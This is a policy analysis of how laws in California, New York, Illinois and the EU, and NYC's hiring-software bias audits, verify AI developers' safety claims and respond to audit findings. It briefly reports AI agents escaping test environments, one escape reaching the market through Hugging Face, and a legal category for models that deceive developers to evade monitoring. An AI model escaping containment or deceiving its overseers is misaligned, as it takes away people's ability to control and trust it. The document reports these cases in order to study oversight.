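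SB 53 is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack because its duty to report could exclude an expensive break-in that injures nobody. Most categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that materialises. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't come from a test designed to provoke it. Prosecutors can avoid these definitions by using a general law on unfair practices, but they then have to persuade a court that careless testing was unfair or that a particular statement misled people.

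California is expanding its capacity to investigate. In February 2026, Bonta's office announced a programme to build its own AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Newsom has since signed an executive order to accelerate oversight and two bills to strengthen safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

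### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the amended RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, mainly requires developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

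Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws but also requires an annual outside audit, an idea California had dropped. The law takes effect at the start of 2027. Its duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An Illinois act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and have technical expertise in AI safety.

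The audit will check whether a developer followed its own framework, which is narrower than checking whether its model is safe. If the framework promises a weak test and the developer runs it properly, the audit can find no violations. The developer also hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reforms there. According to law firms' summaries, the Illinois rule doesn't include the random assignment of auditors or the back-checks that made auditors in Gujarat report more honestly.

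An auditor checking compliance needs to see the developer's records, which might not match a false public statement. Developers can hardly avoid the Illinois rule, because they will operate there as well as in California and New York. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws together a de facto national standard. The first audit reports will probably not appear before late 2028.

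Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, though several proposals would change who checks a developer's claims. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That article also describes the MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

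### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can question developers directly. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release.

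Article 91 of the act lets the Commission demand documents and other information showing whether a developer has met its obligations. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. If the information isn't sufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. In May 2026, the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

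Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies can show how they will comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are so scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

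Questioning a company helps only if it knows the answers, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. She also said that developers had reported incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November the Commission therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

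The act also may not cover everything a developer does before release. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market, so the Commission's position could lead to the first legal disputes between it and the companies.

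Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

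### A false claim of random sampling

Suppose the developer with 10,000 transcripts announces that it reviewed a random 500 and found no serious failure, such as a wrong drug dose. Its staff actually kept drawing random samples of 500, up to a limit of twenty, until one showed no serious failure. Whether any of these laws would catch the claim depends on what the claim is about and who sees the records.

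| Law | Does it cover the announcement? | Who would have to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC Act and state consumer laws | Yes, if the claim is likely to influence customers | An employee who reports it, or an investigator who already has a reason to demand the records |
| California's SB 53 | Only if it concerns catastrophic risk or the company's framework | An employee, who would then have to persuade the Attorney General to sue |
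| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably only in similar circumstances | Probably an employee or a state investigator |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Probably only in similar circumstances | The annual auditor, if the framework promises such reviews and the auditor asks how staff drew the sample |
| EU AI Act | Mainly through the company's answers to the Commission | An official who asks about the sampling and can check the reply |

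A wrong drug dose usually harms one patient, so it falls far short of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people. If the company had instead reviewed the transcripts for help with biological weapons, the same false claim would be a statement about catastrophic risk. The general consumer laws apply most broadly here, but the companies that settled under them paid no fine.

Under the European rule, the Commission might have no power to punish an inaccurate blog post about drug doses. But if it formally asked how the company samples transcripts for safety testing, and the company repeated the false account, the reply could lead to a fine.

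The size of the fine also matters. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. If the Commission imposed the full amount, a false reply that protects €10 million of business would become unprofitable once the chance of exposure reached 1.6%. Under a single $1 million penalty in California, a false claim worth $10 million would become unprofitable only when that chance reached 91%.

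Enforcing any of these laws requires evidence, which the developer might not have kept. If staff saved only the seed for the final draw, rerunning it would reveal nothing about any earlier draws, as with the IRS's tax returns. An investigator might find the other draws in computer logs or an old message, or an employee might remember them. None of the frontier AI laws described here clearly requires the developer to record how many samples it drew.

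A test can be designed to provide the missing evidence. If the developer had publicly promised to commit to its list and draw the sample from a randomness beacon, a substituted sample would be obvious to a customer and easy to prove in court. Without such a promise, enforcing the law depends on someone inside the company revealing the substitution.

### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of California's SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, defend it as a response to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims,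 and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer joined the state office that receives incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Singer and colleagues also admit that California should go further than SB 53, by strengthening independent evaluation and making sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

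There are good reasons to give developers flexibility in how they test. Methods of testing AI change within months, and a statute that prescribed a particular benchmark in 2025 would probably be out of date already. Companies also disagree in good faith about how to measure things like long-range autonomy. But SB 53 relies far more on trust than on verification. The Attorney General may investigate a developer's claims but has no duty to check any of them, and the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries written by the developers. Audits would have made checking routine, but they were removed from the bill.

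Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She thinks evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise" unless there are measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems and clear responsibility for fixing them. Illinois's audits will meet at most some of these conditions, because they test whether the developer followed a plan it wrote.

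Legislators could require better records without choosing the tests. The IntelliVision order comes close to this, since it lets the company use any test that experts accept as long as it documents all its testing, including information that contradicts the results. A similar duty for every large developer would cost little compared with the testing itself, and it would give Illinois's auditors, California's prosecutors and the Commission's officials records to compare with the published account. A developer could still destroy the records, but it would be breaking a clear rule and would need its staff to keep quiet about it.

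## What happens when audits take place but nobody enforces them?

Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. New York City already requires audits of hiring software, and the European Union requires them for large online platforms. Independent evaluators have published hundreds of reports on AI models, though usually no law requires the developer to respond. These audits and reports leave a public record, so researchers can count how often a bad result or a missing audit had consequences.

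### The bias audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bans employers from using certain software to assess candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains what an audit must contain. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, or how highly it scores them. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate gives its impact ratio. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women for interview, the women's ratio is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination.

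The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The guidance leaves much of the rest to the employer and its auditor:

- The city doesn't approve auditors. An auditor may not work for the employer or the software's vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but the employer does the hiring.
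- No rule fixes which period or region the data must cover. An employer can therefore choose the population, although the summary should explain any limits.
- The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
- The law requires no action after a bad result. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 can keep using it and still comply with Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination apply.

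### Who decides whether a tool is covered

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can meet the city's standard: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors.

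Suppose two companies rent the same program to score job applicants. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and experience 25%. The second gives the interview 40%, the score 35% and experience 25%. Only the first company needs an audit, unless the second uses the score to overrule its managers. Applicants would see the same online form at both companies, so they couldn't tell from it which one needs an audit.

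Each employer applies these tests to itself. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role. The software's vendor knows which customers use the program but has no duty to arrange an audit.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits of 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

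The researchers also emailed the employers in case the students had missed something, and found two more audits. Of the 26 companies that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply.

Most of the employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

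These limits matter less than a gap in the law. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, or it might not use such software, or might use it in a way that falls outside the three tests. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. If 20 of the 391 employers were covered, the 18 audits would mean that 90% complied. If 200 were covered, the figure would be 9%. Nobody knows which is closer, because no public body has a list of employers that use covered tools.

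The published audits were also suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) for a companion study, *Auditing Work*, that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer in the Cornell research had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and didn't respond when the researchers asked about it.

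Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. Fines for hiding one run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year would cost at most $547,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Hidden audits are also hard to detect.

Auditors had also used the 2% rule to omit 20% of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups, so applicants from those groups learned nothing about how the tool treated them.

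### The state comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. The comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

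Even a perfect hotline would have received few complaints, because an applicant who sees no notice can't know whether the employer uses a tool or how much weight it gives the tool's score.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. These violations are unproven, but the difference suggests that the department's review was superficial. The department's staff had not followed its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

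The department took the names of the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already posted audits, so its review couldn't have found the most serious violation, which is posting no audit.

Commissioner Mayuga had told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also mentioned the small number of complaints and promised to continue "an education-first approach".

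After the review, the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the complaint process, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because the department had no good way of finding any.

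*Null Compliance* attributed this to the law, which it said gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller, however, concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt, who report the comptroller's conclusion, work for a consultancy that offers audits under the law, so they have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

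### New leadership in 2026

The department has since become much more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, which could supply the expertise that Mayuga said was missing.

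On 1 October the department and two other city agencies declared that a company can't avoid responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

The department's largest recent success was in a different field. In September it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, which had allegedly underpaid workers or paid them late. The settlement lets workers send details of their trips directly to the department, whose analysts can use them to find further violations. Delivery workers know how far they drove and how much they received, but job applicants have no comparable record of what the software did with their applications,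 so the department would have to get that information from employers.

In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described tighter enforcement of Local Law 144 as a possibility if the department carried out the comptroller's recommendations. Cunningham and Witt warned employers not to assume that little enforcement meant low risk. The new staff may well prove them right, but employers still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

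### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves less room for that kind of discretion. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it publishes the list. Anyone can compare the list with the published audits and see which audits are missing. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations in the EU's General Court and lost in 2025.

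Article 37 of the act requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The same firm can't audit a company for more than ten years in a row, and it can't have sold the company other services on the same matters in the year before the audit. But the company still chooses its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reforms there.

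A Commission regulation published in February 2024 requires auditors to reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence. Any samples they use should be representative and take account of changes to the service, personalised algorithms and groups such as minors. Auditors have to explain their samples, but the regulation doesn't require a public seed or a draw that outsiders can repeat.

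Unlike New York's employers, a platform must respond to any audit that is less than fully positive. It has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken. It must then publish the audit and its own report, though it can remove confidential information.

The Commission can also impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine under the act, €120 million, to X, formerly Twitter, on 5 December 2025. It found that X's blue check marks misled users, because anyone could buy the "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. It also found that X's advertising database fell short of the act's requirements and that X had obstructed researchers entitled to public data. On the same day, the Commission closed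 a case about TikTok's advertising database by accepting binding promises to improve it.

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024. The companies published their first audits in late 2024, so the audits did not start the case. The case shows that the Commission will fine a platform after its own investigation, which took two years here, but it does not show that a bad audit leads to a fine.

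### What AI developers do with outside findings

No public body requires most of the outside evaluations of AI models, and developers generally have no legal duty to answer them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines what happened after evaluators found a problem. The researchers narrowed down the findings in stages:

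1. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They kept 211 adverse findings. Each rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks recognise.
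3. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had defined in advance.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company.

Casper and his co-authors found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

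These figures depend on a strict definition of a response. It had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly link it to the finding.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Under the study's rules, the developer has responded if it adds a filter and credits the report in its release notes, but not if it adds the filter without mentioning the report, or thanks the evaluator and changes nothing. The 154 findings therefore include problems that companies ignored and problems that they may have fixed without crediting the report, and the study's method can't separate the two.

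### Fixes that nobody announces

Companies may act on audit findings without saying so. Describing a new safeguard in detail can help people get around it, and saying that it responds to an outsider's finding also admits that the earlier model had the problem, which a plaintiff could quote in court. Some changes also have many causes, so a developer that retrains its filters every month may not know which report prompted which improvement.

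*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, acknowledges that it probably underestimates what companies do because it relies on public documents. It suggests using surveys and interviews to find private measures, and incident reports and enforcement actions as independent evidence.

Unreported fixes probably do lower the 86%, but there would have to be a great many of them to reverse the conclusion. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 of the 179 significant findings, or 43%, would still have gone unfixed. For nine in ten of the 179 to have led to a fix, companies would have had to fix about 136 of the 154 without publicly linking the fix to the finding.

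Unpublished evidence can count against a company. The examples that Anthropic withheld from its risk report lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. A response that receives public credit may also be less effective than it sounds. *Unmitigated?* similarly points out that companies that acknowledge a risk have not necessarily done anything effective about it.

Casper and his co-authors conclude only that the public record contains little evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can verify. This claim is narrower than saying that developers ignore 86% of serious findings, and the evidence supports it well. It also matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, such as a hospital that reads about a dangerous flaw and can't tell whether the developer has fixed it.

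Outsiders could settle some of these cases without the company's help by repeating the original test on the current model. If the model still gives instructions for growing the virus, the developer hasn't fixed the problem. If it refuses, something has changed, although a model that has learned to recognise that one test might still fail a slightly different one.

### Coverage, baselines and the duty to respond

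The three cases differ in who decides what an audit or evaluation covers, whether outsiders know how many there should be, and what has to happen after a bad result.

| | New York's hiring software | The EU's large platforms | Outside evaluations of AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides what is covered | Each employer | The Commission, by a user threshold | Evaluators, within the access that developers allow |
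| Can outsiders tell what is missing? | No | Yes, from the published list | No, because some findings never come out |
| Required response to a bad result | None under Local Law 144 | Fix it or explain why not | Generally none |
| Public record | 18 audits from 391 employers | A €120 million fine on X, after a separate investigation | Specific company responses to 25 of 179 significant findings |

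In New York, letting employers decide whether the law covers them does the most damage, because it makes every other part of the law harder to enforce. If employers had to file a short statement with the city, saying either that they use a covered tool or that they don't and why, the department would have a list to sample from, and a false statement would be a clear violation. Some state legislators have proposed bills that, according to Fisher Phillips, would instead close the loophole for employers whose managers make the final decision, and would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. Applicants would then have a reason to look for violations, but they would still need a way to find out that a tool had assessed them.

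Lawmakers elsewhere may respond to weak audits by leaving them out of their own laws. Connecticut's new law on hiring software, which Cunningham and Witt describe as partly derived from New York's, takes effect in October 2027. It requires employers to tell applicants about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses, but doesn't require a bias audit. Courts may still consider evidence that an employer tested for bias when judging a discrimination claim.

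The baseline in the study of AI evaluations is incomplete because its 1,120 findings come from published reports. The count leaves out anything evaluators would have found if a developer had let them in, and anything a developer refused them permission to publish. Anthropic, for example, still requires evaluators in its lowest tier to get its approval before publishing. The missing findings may well be worse than average, as New York's unpublished audits seem to be.

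A duty to respond would help even where penalties are small, because a company's silence would be a visible breach. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes one version, in which a company that received a bad result would have to document what it did in response and why, and send this to the evaluator and the public body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system and check that the correction hadn't caused related problems elsewhere. The overseer would get the full findings, including confidential ones, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, its result and its limitations.

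This would remove most of the uncertainty about silent fixes. A developer could keep the details of a new filter from the public but would still have to show the evaluator that it works. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, Casper and his co-authors similarly recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

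But a duty alone may not be enough, since many sponsors of US clinical trials missed the legal deadline for posting results and the FDA fined nobody. The overseer would need the staff to read companies' replies and the power to act when a company doesn't reply. New York's department had the power to fine employers, but for two years it mostly waited for complaints, which the city's 311 hotline often misrouted.
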